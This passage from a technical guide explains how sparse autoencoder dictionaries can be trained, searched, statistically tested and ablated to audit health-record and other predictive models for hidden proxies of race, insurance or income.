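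(4.2, 4.9) = 5.04 × (0.6, 0.8) + (1, 1) + (0.176, −0.132)

The last pair is the error, and its squared length is 0.048. Diabetes at 3.2 and kidney disease at 3.9 would reproduce the activation exactly but use two features. With an L1 penalty with *λ* = 0.1, Medicaid also has the lower loss, at 0.048 + 0.504 = 0.55 compared with 0.71 for the two diseases. The penalty would then shrink the Medicaid strength slightly, from 5.04 to 4.99.

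The sparser answer may be wrong. A privately insured patient with both diseases could have exactly the same activation, and the SAE's Medicaid feature would still activate. Such coincidences are rarer with hundreds of neurons, but the auditor still has to check a supposed Medicaid feature against patients' actual insurance.

### Which layer

The best evidence on layers in health-record models comes from *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, 2026). They studied FlatASCEND, a transformer with 14.5 million parameters that predicts the next event in a patient's history. Each event is one token, such as a sepsis diagnosis or a blood test result in the top fifth. They trained TopK SAEs at ten points in the model, from the input to the final layer. Each SAE has 3,072 features for 384 neurons, with 16 features active at a time.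 They did this for both the MIMIC-IV dataset, from intensive care at a Boston hospital, and the INSPECT dataset, which covers 19,000 outpatients.

At the input, the features mostly duplicated the tokens. In the INSPECT dictionary, 46% of them responded to only one type of token, and the average feature responded to 2.9 types. By layer 6, the average was 29.9. One layer-6 feature in the MIMIC-IV dictionary responded to high troponin (a sign of heart damage), a high white-cell count and electrolyte replacement. It was also the strongest single predictor of death.

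A proxy is often a pattern across several inputs, so an auditor is more likely to find it in the middle or later layers than at the input. At the final layer, the auditor can also calculate each feature's direct contribution to the model's score if the score is a weighted sum of that layer's activations. With weights *w*, feature *i* adds *f*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) × (*w·v*<sub>i</sub>) to the score.

Later layers can be harder to decompose, however. FlatASCEND's SAEs reproduced almost all of the variance in the activations at the input, but only 85% (INSPECT) or 90% (MIMIC-IV) at layer 6. This is a reason to train dictionaries at several layers, starting with those where a probe can detect the attribute and changing the activation still changes the output.

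### How many features, and how many active

A small dictionary tends to have broad features, and a large one more specific ones. For an audit, a broad "public insurance" feature is easier to find and test than twenty features for public insurance combined with particular diseases. But a dictionary that is too small may have no feature for a rare attribute.

In FlatASCEND, the number of active features affected explained variance far more than the size of the dictionary did. With 16 active features, increasing the dictionary from 1,536 to 6,144 features raised the explained variance at layer 6 only from 84.2% to 85.1%. With a dictionary of 3,072 features, increasing the number of active features from 8 to 32 raised it from 67% to 94%. Sainsbury and colleagues chose 16 as the best compromise between sparsity and reconstruction. An auditor worried about missing an attribute might prefer 32,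 which leaves 6% of the variance unexplained instead of 15%.

Allowing more active features has a cost, because it makes the dictionary depend more on chance. Training starts from random numbers set by a seed, and a different seed can lead to different features. To measure this, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of the language model GPT-2, changing only the seed. They counted a feature as recurring if another run contained one with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, so this allows an angle of about 45 degrees. They also compared other designs, all with 16,384 features:

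| SAE design | Average active features | Variance explained | Features recurring in at least 95% of runs | Features recurring in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) also found that L1 SAEs were more stable than TopK SAEs at the same sparsity. JumpReLU looks like a good default for an audit because, in the GPT-2 comparison, it reconstructed activations almost as well as TopK and had about a third as many features that almost never recurred.

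### A public dictionary or a new one

Public dictionaries exist for several popular open language models. Using one avoids the need to train a new dictionary. They often come with a label for each feature and are usually trained on hundreds of millions of tokens or more. But a dictionary fits only the model and layer whose activations it was trained on, so no public dictionary will fit a hospital's own classifier. Because general text contains few clinical notes, a public dictionary may also lack features for concepts that are common in hospitals, and its labels can mislead on clinical text.

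Training the dictionary on data from the model's own domain gives it a chance to represent that domain's concepts. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* reports features for medical devices and other clinical concepts in the radiology model MAIRA-2. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of EEG Foundation Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lehn-Schiøler, Kjær and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries for three models of brain-wave recordings and related the features to patients' age, sex and medication.

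The main argument against a domain dictionary is that it needs a lot of data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5 to 50 million tokens of web text and compared them with SAEs trained on 500 million. Reconstruction came close to the 500-million-token level with much less data, but the features needed more data to stabilize. For a variant of TopK on the language model Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of features had a close match in the 500-million-token dictionary after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. In another pair of dictionaries, the best available match for a feature about cancer and medical research was a feature for mathematical expressions and code.

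These figures may make small datasets look worse than they are, because two dictionaries trained on the full data wouldn't match perfectly either. When Paulo and Belrose trained dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B with different random seeds, only 30% of the features were shared. Even so, good reconstruction on a few million tokens of hospital notes doesn't show that the individual features are reliable.

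Domain data also needs cleaning. In an early version of *Beyond Label Attention* (2024), a study of automated medical coding, the SAEs learned many irrelevant features because the team hadn't removed padding, the filler tokens that make texts the same length. The team had to train new SAEs.

A compromise is to keep the public dictionary and train a second SAE on its reconstruction errors on domain text. Gadgil and colleagues describe an existing method, SAE Boost, that does this. The method keeps the well-tested general features and adds new ones for what they miss, but it requires a public dictionary for the model.

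### What a dictionary can lose: FlatASCEND

Sparse features are only useful for an audit if they keep the information the model has. Sainsbury and colleagues tested this by predicting death from the average strength of each layer-6 feature over a patient's record. For comparison, they trained the same kind of classifier on ordinary activations and on counts of each event. They also tested the model, FlatASCEND, on eICU, a dataset from 208 American hospitals. They trained a new SAE on eICU but didn't retrain FlatASCEND.

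| AUC for predicting death | SAE features | Ordinary activations | Event counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, first 48 hours | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.827 |
| MIMIC-IV, first 48 hours | 0.836 | 0.914 | 0.864 |
| INSPECT, first year of records | 0.697 | 0.800 | 0.785 |

The eICU difference is small enough to be due to chance. On MIMIC-IV, the features did worse than counting events, so the SAE must have discarded useful information from the input. The INSPECT result suggests the same, but it is based on only 41 deaths. SAE features beat ordinary activations when the classifiers used data from the whole hospital stay, with an AUC of 0.997 against 0.975 on MIMIC-IV. But a full record includes events that reveal the outcome, such as orders for comfort care.

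The features were also poor at representing quantities. On full INSPECT records, ordinary activations explained 67% of the variance in length of stay, and SAE features explained 13%. Allowing 128 active features instead of 16 made this worse. An SAE may be better suited to finding a category such as insurance type than a continuous property such as age, although this result comes from one model and a simple kind of classifier.

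Across three seeds, only 21% of the layer-6 features in the INSPECT dictionary recurred, compared with 42% at the input. Sainsbury and colleagues attribute the low figure to the small model and its narrow vocabulary, and advise treating individual features as illustrations. The small dataset may also have contributed, because reproducibility in the language models depended strongly on data. Gerasimov and colleagues found the opposite trend with depth in GPT-2 and Gemma-2, where features generally became more stable in later layers.

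FlatASCEND receives no race tokens, so it would be a natural model to search for a race proxy. The study didn't do this and only compared the accuracy of death predictions by race, with just 28 deaths among Black patients.

### What a dictionary can reveal: MIMIC-IV and UK Biobank

*Probing Clinical Concepts in an EHR Foundation Model via Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, examined another transformer trained on MIMIC-IV. A language model described the features based on the records that activated them. The features grouped illnesses differently from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the standard system of diagnosis codes, and some single features appeared to match known syndromes. Altering activations in earlier layers measurably changed later features, which suggests that the model builds its representations of these syndromes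 from simpler ones. An auditor who searched only for features that match ICD codes could miss such groupings, including any that act as proxies.

*TRAIL-UKB* (Antal, Csutora and colleagues, November 2026) contains the most detailed catalogue so far, an atlas of a two-layer transformer trained to fill in missing events in the diagnosis histories of 502,383 UK Biobank participants. The team trained a JumpReLU SAE with 4,096 features on each layer, and 7,712 of the 8,192 features were active at least once. The reconstructions captured more than 99.7% of the variance, and substituting them for a layer's activations left the model's top prediction unchanged in about 98% of cases.

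One feature in the atlas reflected how the data had been recorded. Self-reported diagnoses accounted for 98.6% of its activation, which was concentrated on July 1, probably a placeholder for unknown dates. Moving these events to June 15 switched the feature off every time, and moving other events to July 1 switched it on in 91% of cases. The model never received the source of a diagnosis as an input, but the date had become a proxy for it. Other features that tracked the recording source appeared only in the second layer, which is further evidence for looking beyond the first.

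A feature for prostate cancer is active only in men, but the diagnosis already implies that. To check whether a feature in their atlas carries information beyond its diagnoses, Antal and colleagues calculate what to expect from the diagnoses alone. If 80% of a feature's activation falls on a diagnosis whose patients are 60% women, and 20% on one whose patients are 30% women, the expected share of women is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30% = 54%. An actual share of 90% would suggest that the feature also carries information about sex. In the atlas, one reflux feature had 99.6% of its activation in people who also had gastritis or duodenitis, compared with 31% expected from the diagnoses alone.

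When the team treated each neuron as a feature that is active only beyond a threshold, simple rules could predict its activity slightly better than that of the SAE's features. But these thresholded neurons left 81% of the variance unexplained, compared with 0.2% for the SAE, so they missed most of what the model represents.

### Signs of a poor dictionary

Dead features are those that are never active. The UK Biobank dictionaries had 480, and another 545 features were active fewer than ten times. Dead features aren't misleading, but they waste capacity that may be needed to represent a rare attribute. Researchers usually address them during training. Sainsbury and colleagues restarted any feature that had been inactive for 1,000 steps, using the inputs that the SAE reconstructed worst.

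A large error term is especially serious here because it may contain the protected attribute. If a dictionary has no race feature, race may be absent from the activations, or the SAE may have left it out. An auditor can distinguish these cases by training a probe to predict race from the error alone. The probe is worth training even when the error is small, because an attribute can account for very little of the variance in the activations and still affect the model's score.

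The error also complicates experiments, because replacing an activation with its reconstruction removes the error, which can change the output even if the auditor hasn't changed any feature. Sainsbury and colleagues avoided this by keeping the original activation and adding only the change caused by altering features, which reduced the noise by a factor of about 86. Even with less noise, when they removed features for slow blood clotting, the effect on the model's response to the blood thinner warfarin never fell clearly outside the range for random sets of features.

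The SAE may also split an attribute across many features. A dictionary might have separate features for Medicaid patients with asthma, with diabetes and in childbirth, instead of one Medicaid feature. Each would look like a medical feature slightly correlated with Medicaid, and removing one would leave the others in place. In a related fault called absorption, a general Medicaid feature exists but fails to activate for Medicaid patients with asthma because the more specific feature activates instead. An auditor can check for both faults by comparing how well the best single feature predicts the attribute with how well the best 5 or 20 do together.

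More data doesn't reliably fix absorption, according to Ghosh and colleagues. *Glyph* uses a nested dictionary instead. Training requires the first few features to reconstruct the activation by themselves, a larger group that includes them to do the same, and so on. This pushes the early features towards broad concepts and leaves finer distinctions to the later ones.

Finally, a feature may vanish when the auditor trains the SAE again with a new seed. In GPT-2, each of these features mattered little. Removing them did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable features. The unstable features mostly responded to surface details such as punctuation and fragments of words. Training on more text reduced their share, but about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

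When a feature disappears under a new seed, the information it carried may remain. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different runs covered much the same region of the activation space but divided it differently, just as a map's axes can be north and east or north-east and south-east. If a race feature disappears, the auditor should therefore check whether a combination of features in the new dictionary carries the same information.

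Plausible labels can't replace this test. SAEs trained on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights still produced features whose automatic labels scored well, but very few of those features recurred across seeds.

In the UK Biobank atlas, 53% of features recurred in at least two of three runs and 37% in all three. These figures aren't comparable with FlatASCEND's 21%, because features in the atlas were also matched by which diagnoses and patients activated them. Features for single diagnoses recurred most often, at 77%, and most types that depended on a patient's wider history were less reliable. This makes an audit harder, because a proxy is likely to depend on several parts of the record.

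### Combining several SAEs

If each run finds only some of the features, several runs can be combined. Gadgil and colleagues tested two ways to do this, bagging and boosting. Bagging trains SAEs from different seeds, averages their reconstructions and puts all their features into one list. Boosting trains SAEs in sequence, each on the error left by those before it, and adds up the reconstructions. With eight SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, both methods did better than a single SAE with the same total number of features. Boosting explained 99.5% of the variance and bagging 97.4%, compared with 94.8% for the single SAE. The average similarity between a feature and its closest match in other runs was 0.58 for boosting, 0.63 for bagging and 0.27 for the single SAE.

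The gains were much smaller in a test that was closer to an audit and used a smaller language model. The team trained a classifier on biographies in which, for example, the professors were men and the nurses were women. They removed the 20 features most closely tied to gender and measured how far this closed the accuracy gap with a classifier trained on balanced data. For professors and nurses, boosting closed 6.6% of the gap, the large SAE 4.7% and bagging 2.1%. Bagging probably did worst because it collects near-copies of the same gender feature from different runs, so removing 20 leaves other copies in place.

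To avoid duplicates, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs, removed near-copies, kept those most likely to recur and briefly trained the result as a new SAE. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and contained far fewer unstable features. This seems the better use of several runs for an auditor who plans to remove features next. Boosting may be preferable for a first search because it leaves less of the activation in the error term, where an attribute could go unnoticed.

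## Searching the dictionary for features that carry the attribute

An auditor can search a trained dictionary for proxies in two ways. One is to rank features by how well they predict the attribute, such as race, and examine the best ones. The other is to rank features by how well they predict the model's score and look for any that shouldn't matter, which can reveal proxies that nobody thought to list.

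### One value per feature for each patient

The auditor first divides the patients into a search set and a held-out set. Splitting by record would put notes about the same person in both sets, so a feature that responded to the name of that person's surgeon would seem to hold up on new data. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, searched two Gemma-2 language models for features related to race. They split the patients at random and kept one discharge summary for each.

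An SAE gives every feature a strength on each token of a note or patch of an image, so the auditor has to pool these strengths into one value per feature for the whole note or image. If a feature has a strength of 8 on one token of an 800-token note and zero elsewhere, its maximum is 8 but its mean is 0.01. The maximum suits facts that appear once in a note, while the mean suits properties that run through the whole record, such as writing style or image texture. Ahsan and Wallace used the maximum. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, records only whether the feature was active anywhere in the text, because the size of a strength is still hard to interpret.

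Both the maximum and Carlson's yes-or-no version depend on record length. A feature that activates by accident on one token in 1,000 will activate at least once in 39% of 500-token notes and 78% of 1,500-token notes. If doctors write longer notes about one group, hundreds of irrelevant features could seem to track that group. Taking the same number of tokens from each note avoids this.

### Ranking the features

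The simplest ranking uses the difference in means. If *z*<sub>i</sub> is the pooled value of feature *i*, its score is

*d*<sub>i</sub> = | average of *z*<sub>i</sub> in group A − average of *z*<sub>i</sub> in group B |

Ranking features by the difference in their mean activation between groups favours features with large activations, so it helps to divide the difference by each feature's standard deviation. Ranking by each feature's AUC ignores scale but undervalues rare features. A feature that is active in 6% of Medicaid patients and no one else has an AUC of only 0.53, even though every patient in whom it is active has Medicaid.

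A third option is to fit one classifier to all the features with an L1 penalty on its weights. Ahsan and Wallace did this. The top feature in the larger model predicted race with an AUC of 0.72 on its own, although only 4.3% of the notes stated the patient's race. The penalty gives a short list, but it tends to keep one of several near-identical features and drop the rest. An auditor who plans to remove the attribute needs the dropped features too, and can find them with one of the single-feature rankings.

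The best of thousands of features will look better in the search set than it really is, so the auditor recalculates its AUC on the held-out patients. The auditor then reads the records on which the feature is most active and some on which it is moderately active, because a feature may be most active on the word "Medicaid" but get most of its AUC from weaker activation on asthma inhalers.

### How many features pass by chance

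With 16,384 features and a 1% threshold, about 164 features will pass even if none is related to the attribute. Carlson gives a similar example in which 100 of 10,000 features really differ between two groups. Even if a 5% threshold passed all 100, it would also pass 495 of the other 9,900, so about 83% of the apparent discoveries would be false.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false discovery below 5%, each feature must have a p-value under 0.05/16,384, or about 0.000003. With 1,000 patients in each group, a feature with few tied values passes the uncorrected 1% test at an AUC of about 0.533, but after the correction its AUC must be about 0.560.

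Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when features overlap, as SAE features do. Shuffling takes the overlap into account:

1. Shuffle the attribute labels among the patients, leaving their records unchanged.
2. Recalculate every feature's AUC and note the one furthest from 0.5.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times.
4. Keep only the real features that are further from 0.5 than 95% of these chance results.

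An auditor who can tolerate a few false leads can note the *k*-th most extreme feature in each shuffle instead, which limits the chance of *k* or more false discoveries. Carlson proves that a related resampling method works, under certain conditions, even when there are far more features than records. Confirmation on the held-out set is then easier because it involves fewer tests. If the auditor tests only 20 features there, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/20, or 0.0025.

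In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) controls the share of false discoveries with knockoffs, which are synthetic copies of the features that imitate their correlations but add no information about the label. A classifier takes the features and their copies as inputs, and each feature's score is the size of its weight minus the size of its copy's weight. An irrelevant feature is as likely to score below −*t* as above *t*, so the number of features below −*t* is an estimate of how many above *t* are false discoveries.

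On film-review sentiment, this method selected 129 of 512 features at a target of 10% false discoveries. Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations, but a feature can also miss the threshold because it is weak or duplicates another. The method isn't ready for audits, because it tested only the 512 most active of 32,768 features, which would leave out a feature for a rare attribute. Enkhbayar also drew the copies from a normal distribution, although SAE feature strengths are never negative and are often exactly zero.

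None of these corrections helps much when the dataset is very large. With 10,000 patients in each group, an AUC of 0.52 passes even the Bonferroni threshold, and real groups of patients differ slightly in almost everything. So an auditor also needs to choose a minimum effect size before the search.

### Comparing patients with the same outcome

Many features will pass because the disease itself is more common in one group. Suppose 30% of Medicaid patients and 10% of privately insured patients have asthma, and an asthma feature is active in 90% of people with asthma and 2% of those without. The feature will be active in 28% of Medicaid patients and 11% of privately insured patients, although it responds only to asthma. The gap disappears if the auditor repeats the ranking separately for patients with and without asthma. A feature whose activity still differs between insurance groups carries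 information beyond the diagnosis.

*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) describes a way to do this in one step. The method subtracts each outcome group's average from both the feature and the attribute, then fits the L1 classifier to what remains. It also gives more weight to patients in small outcome groups, so that rare diseases still influence the fit. Xu, Liu and Ai tested the method on summaries of US Congress bills in which they had planted differences for it to find. When the relevant group was rare, it recovered these differences with an F1 score of 0.53 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.23 for an ordinary L1 ranking.

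Subtracting averages fails when the difference between groups changes direction with the outcome. Among patients with the disease, a feature might be more common in those on Medicaid, but among patients without the disease it might be less common in those on Medicaid, so the differences cancel. Xu and colleagues handle this by also giving the classifier the product of each feature and the outcome. Only this method recovered reversed differences, but it did no better than the ordinary ranking when the relevant group was rare. If there are only a few outcomes, ranking the features separately for each one and comparing the lists is simpler.

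The auditor should also keep the original ranking, because the recorded outcome may be biased. If patients without good insurance get fewer tests, they also get fewer diagnoses, so a feature for a recorded diagnosis carries information about access to care. Comparing only patients with the same recorded diagnosis hides that information.

### Describing features in words

After ranking, the auditor may have hundreds of features to read, and a language model can draft descriptions of them. Ahsan and Wallace gave Llama-3.1-70B the ten passages on which a feature was strongest and ten on which it was inactive, and the model described what the active passages had in common.

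They did this because the public descriptions of Gemma-2's features, which were based on general text, were often wrong for hospital notes. A feature labeled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" was active on heart-valve replacements. Another, described as being about highway development, was active on words such as "bypass" and actually concerned blood flow and dialysis. Descriptions can also be wrong on general text. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a feature that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

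To score a description, a second language model uses it to predict where the feature is active. There are four common scores:

- **Detection:** the model decides which passages activate the feature.
- **Fuzzing:** the model decides whether the marked words in a passage fit the description. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced both this score and detection.
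- **Simulation:** the model estimates the feature's strength on each token, and the score is the correlation with the real strengths.
- **Purity:** the model labels how well each passage fits the description, and the score is high if the feature is strongest on the passages that fit.

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) tested the stability of these scores by rescoring about 250 features in each of two language models while changing one step at a time. The researchers measured agreement as the share of the variation in scores that came from lasting differences between features, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Detection was the most stable score overall. Its agreement in the two models was 0.75 and 0.85 when a different language model wrote the descriptions, but only 0.18 and 0.07 when the researchers drew a different random sample of passages. The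 ten features with the highest detection scores in one sample overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as chance would predict. Fuzzing was unreliable under every change.

It is therefore safer for an auditor to choose features by their association with the attribute, describe them using text from the model's own domain, and average the detection score over several samples. The auditor shouldn't use description scores to decide which features to examine.

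Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, derive how accurate a description has to be. Let *S* be the difference in the average target, such as a risk score between 0 and 1, between records with and without a feature. If *S'* is the same difference for records that do and don't fit the description, then

*S'* ≥ *S* − (1 − *m*)/*q*

Here *m* is the lower of two percentages: how often the feature is active when the description fits, and how often the description fits when the feature is active. *q* is the smaller of the share of records without the feature and the share without the described concept. Suppose the average risk score is 0.45 when a feature is active and 0.25 otherwise, so *S* is 0.20, and the feature and the concept are each present in 10% of records, so *q* is 0.9. If *m* is 90%, the average score of records that fit the description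 must be higher than that of other records by at least 0.20 − 0.1/0.9 = 0.09. If *m* is 80%, the formula doesn't guarantee any difference, and the auditor has to label records by hand or with a language model to see whether the described concept goes with higher scores.

### Starting from the model's output

Movva and colleagues designed their method to find what in a text predicts a target, such as which headlines get the most clicks. They train an SAE on numerical representations of the texts, use an L1 penalty to select the features that predict the target, and have a language model describe each feature. Across three real datasets, 45 of the 60 resulting hypotheses were statistically significant, compared with at most 24 for any of the three other methods.

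An audit would search for features that predict the model's own score. Suppose the search on a model that predicts death returns 30 features. Some, such as high troponin, are good medical reasons for a higher score. Others might describe a hospital ward, a type of form or a style of writing. The auditor would check whether any of these predicts race, insurance or another attribute in the held-out data. This search could find a feature like the one that Antal and colleagues traced to the placeholder date July 1, even if no one had listed dates as possible proxies. Repeating the search among patients with the same outcome helps filter out features that predict the score only because they reflect the disease.

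An L1 penalty can drop a feature that affects only a few patients, even if the effect on them is large. Carlson avoids this by testing every feature separately. Neither approach shows that a feature causes the score to change.

These searches have found faults in datasets. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind were training classifiers to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, and noticed that one of the best features responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a punctuation feature distinguished AI-written from human-written text with an AUC of 0.82, because the AI texts in their dataset more often ended with a full stop.

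### Is the dictionary worth the cost?

Smith and colleagues nevertheless decided to give SAE research a lower priority. On their main task, detecting harmful intent, a plain linear probe reached an AUC of 0.999 even on new types of prompt. No single SAE feature could fit the training data. About 20 features together could, but did worse than the probe on the new prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse than probes trained on the original activations, so the SAE had discarded relevant information.

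Kantamneni and colleagues reached a similar result on 113 classification datasets. They used validation data to choose the best of five standard methods for each dataset, then repeated the choice with SAE-based classifiers as extra options. Adding these classifiers slightly lowered average performance on the test data. It also didn't help when training data were scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong, all common problems in health records.

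The SAE classifiers also generalised less well to test data that differed from the training data. One feature identified the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French. Similarly, a feature for the word "Medicaid" might miss patients whose notes use the name of their state's programme.

Pooling each feature by taking its maximum over the text, instead of using its value on the last token, raised the share of datasets on which SAEs won from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the share fell to 8.7% when the plain probe could learn which tokens to weight most heavily. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that early gains from SAEs repeatedly disappeared once the researchers found a strong alternative.

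Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reply that these tests all start with a known concept. A reconstruction can't contain more information than the original activation, so it's unsurprising that a probe on the original does better. They argue that SAEs are useful for discovering concepts that a researcher couldn't have named in advance. An unreliable feature also does less damage in discovery, because once the researcher has a description of the concept, they can label the data directly and test it without the SAE.

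Kantamneni and colleagues also found the punctuation fault with a plain probe, by running it over 2.8 million tokens of general text and reading where it scored highest. An auditor could do the same with a race probe. However, a dictionary can separate clues that the probe would mix together in one list, such as skin conditions and neighbourhoods. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge this advantage but call it theoretical.

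There is some evidence for this. Peng and colleagues report that Movva's method produced better hypotheses with an SAE than when it selected directly from the original text representations, although the same researchers led both papers. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used SAE features to compare chat models' answers and found, for example, that Grok-4's included requests for more context far more often than GPT-5's. In tests by Xu and colleagues, even the ordinary SAE ranking recovered rare differences better than showing sample texts to a language model and asking what distinguished them (0.23 against at most 0.09). None of these studies looked for proxies in a predictive model.

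Newer training methods haven't clearly closed the gap on known concepts. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared a new training objective with the standard one on 113 labelled tasks. With five features per task, the new objective's average AUC was 0.004 lower, but the paper compared only one pair of SAEs on a small language model.

For a known attribute, it makes sense to start with a linear probe, which takes less compute than a dictionary and is better at showing whether a layer encodes the attribute. A dictionary is worth training if the auditor also needs to know which patterns carry the attribute, or suspects a proxy that isn't on any list. The probe's AUC then provides a benchmark for the dictionary's features. If the probe reaches 0.80 and the 20 best features together reach only 0.65, the dictionary has missed much of the information or spread it across many other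 features.

### Insurance, income and credit

No published study appears to use an SAE to search a model for insurance status or income, or to look for proxies in a credit model. The clinical dictionaries have mostly targeted medical concepts. *Beyond Label Attention* trained a dictionary of 6,144 features on hospital notes to explain diagnosis codes, and *Glyph* combines features from images, reports and laboratory results. Either could be a starting point for an insurance search, but finding race features in a language model doesn't show that insurance features exist or would be as easy to recognise.

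*Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), the closest work on income, did not use a sparse autoencoder. The researchers trained a classifier to predict high or low income from census data that excluded marital status. They then searched the classifier's internal calculations for expressions strongly associated with marital status and found one based on "relationship status", a more detailed version of almost the same variable. After they removed it and retrained the classifier, a new proxy appeared that combined three other inputs. An auditor of a credit model should therefore repeat the search after every attempt to remove a proxy.

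An insurance search on hospital notes could follow Ahsan and Wallace's procedure with a different label. The main additional difficulty is age, because most Medicare patients are older and a ranking of all patients would mostly return features for old age. The auditor would have to compare patients of nearly the same age and with the same outcome, and treat Medicaid and Medicare separately. Each comparison would then include fewer patients, so the search would need a large dataset to find weaker insurance features.

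## Testing whether a prediction depends on a feature

To test whether a model's score depends on a feature the search has found, an auditor changes the feature's strength inside the model, runs the remaining layers as usual and compares the new score with the original.

### Ablation, steering and patching

To change the strength of feature *i* from *f*<sub>i</sub> to *f*<sub>i</sub>′, the auditor moves the activation *x* along the feature's direction *v*<sub>i</sub>:

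*x′* = *x* + (*f*<sub>i</sub>′ − *f*<sub>i</sub>) *v*<sub>i</sub>

This leaves the other features and the error term unchanged. In the earlier two-neuron example, setting the Medicaid feature to zero subtracts 5.04 × (0.6, 0.8) from the activation (4.2, 4.9), leaving (1.18, 0.87).

Ablation sets the feature's strength to zero or to its average across patients. If the score changes, the model was using the feature for that patient. Steering sets the strength to a value the auditor chooses, for example by switching on the Medicaid feature for a patient with private insurance. A change in the score shows that the model can respond to the feature, even if the feature played no part in that patient's actual score. Patching copies the strength from another input, such as a patient with the same diagnosis but different insurance, so the new value is one the model actually produces.

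Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, measure the result of such a change as the indirect effect:

*IE* = *m*(*r* | *a* = *a′*) − *m*(*r*)

Here *m*(*r*) is a number computed from the model's output on record *r*, such as a risk score. The first term is that number after the auditor sets the feature's strength *a* to *a′*, which is zero for a simple ablation. In the paper's example, the two inputs are "The teacher" and "The teachers", and *m* is the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". If copying one feature's strength from the plural input makes "are" much more likely, the model uses that feature to choose the verb.

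### Estimating thousands of effects at once

A long hospital note can activate thousands of features, and an exact test needs a separate run of the model for each one. Attribution patching replaces these runs with a straight-line estimate:

*IE* ≈ (slope of *m* at the original strength) × (*a′* − *a*)

The slope, or gradient, is how much the output changes per unit of change in a feature's strength. One backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all features, so the method needs only two ordinary runs and one backward pass for each pair of inputs.

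The estimate can be poor when the output is not a linear function of the activation *a*. Suppose the score is 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>) with *z* = 0.5*a* − 1, and a patient has *a* = 8. Ablation lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.27, a true effect of −0.68. But the curve is nearly flat at scores near 1. Its slope at *a* = 8 is only 0.023, so attribution patching estimates the effect as 0.023 × (−8) = −0.18.

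Integrated gradients reduces this problem by averaging the slope at several strengths between the new value and the original:

*IE* ≈ [average slope at *αa* + (1 − *α*)*a′*] × (*a′* − *a*), for *α* = 0, 0.1, …, 0.9

In the example, the average slope is 0.089 and the estimate is −0.71, close to the true value. The method needs about ten times as much computation and has to treat features in successive layers separately.

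Marks and colleagues compared both estimates with exact effects in Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. Attribution patching was accurate in most places but underestimated effects in the earliest layers, where integrated gradients did much better. An auditor can use either method to shortlist features and then run exact ablations on them. If the score is a weighted sum of the final layer's activations, the auditor doesn't need an estimate for features in that layer, because ablating a feature removes exactly its direct contribution.

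### Changes in scores and changes in gaps

Suppose a model's mean risk score is 0.80 in group A and 0.50 in group B. After the auditor ablates a feature, the means are 0.62 and 0.48. The gap has fallen from 0.30 to 0.14, so the feature accounted for a little over half of it. The mean fell by 0.18 in group A and 0.02 in group B, and the difference between those two changes is the 0.16 reduction in the gap.

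A feature can have a large effect on scores and none on the gap. If ablation lowered every score by 0.10, the gap would still be 0.30. Both group means would also stay the same if ablation raised half the scores in each group by 0.10 and lowered the other half by 0.10, even though every patient's score had changed. The mean absolute change in patients' scores is therefore worth reporting alongside the gap.

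The choice between setting the feature to zero and setting it to its average also matters. Suppose each unit of the feature's strength adds 0.02 to the score, and the mean strength is 9 in group A and 1 in group B. Setting the feature to zero gives mean scores of 0.62 and 0.48. If the groups are the same size, the overall average strength is 5, and setting everyone to 5 gives means of 0.72 and 0.58. The gap is 0.14 either way, but far more people might exceed a threshold of 0.60 when the feature is set to its average. When the output isn't a weighted sum, the two methods can also give different gaps.

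Ablating a feature can narrow the gap between groups even if the feature isn't a proxy. Ablating the asthma feature could narrow the gap between insurance groups in the earlier example, where asthma was more common among Medicaid patients. The auditor should repeat the comparison among patients with the same outcome, and ablate random features of similar strength to see how much the gap changes by chance.

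### From single effects to a circuit

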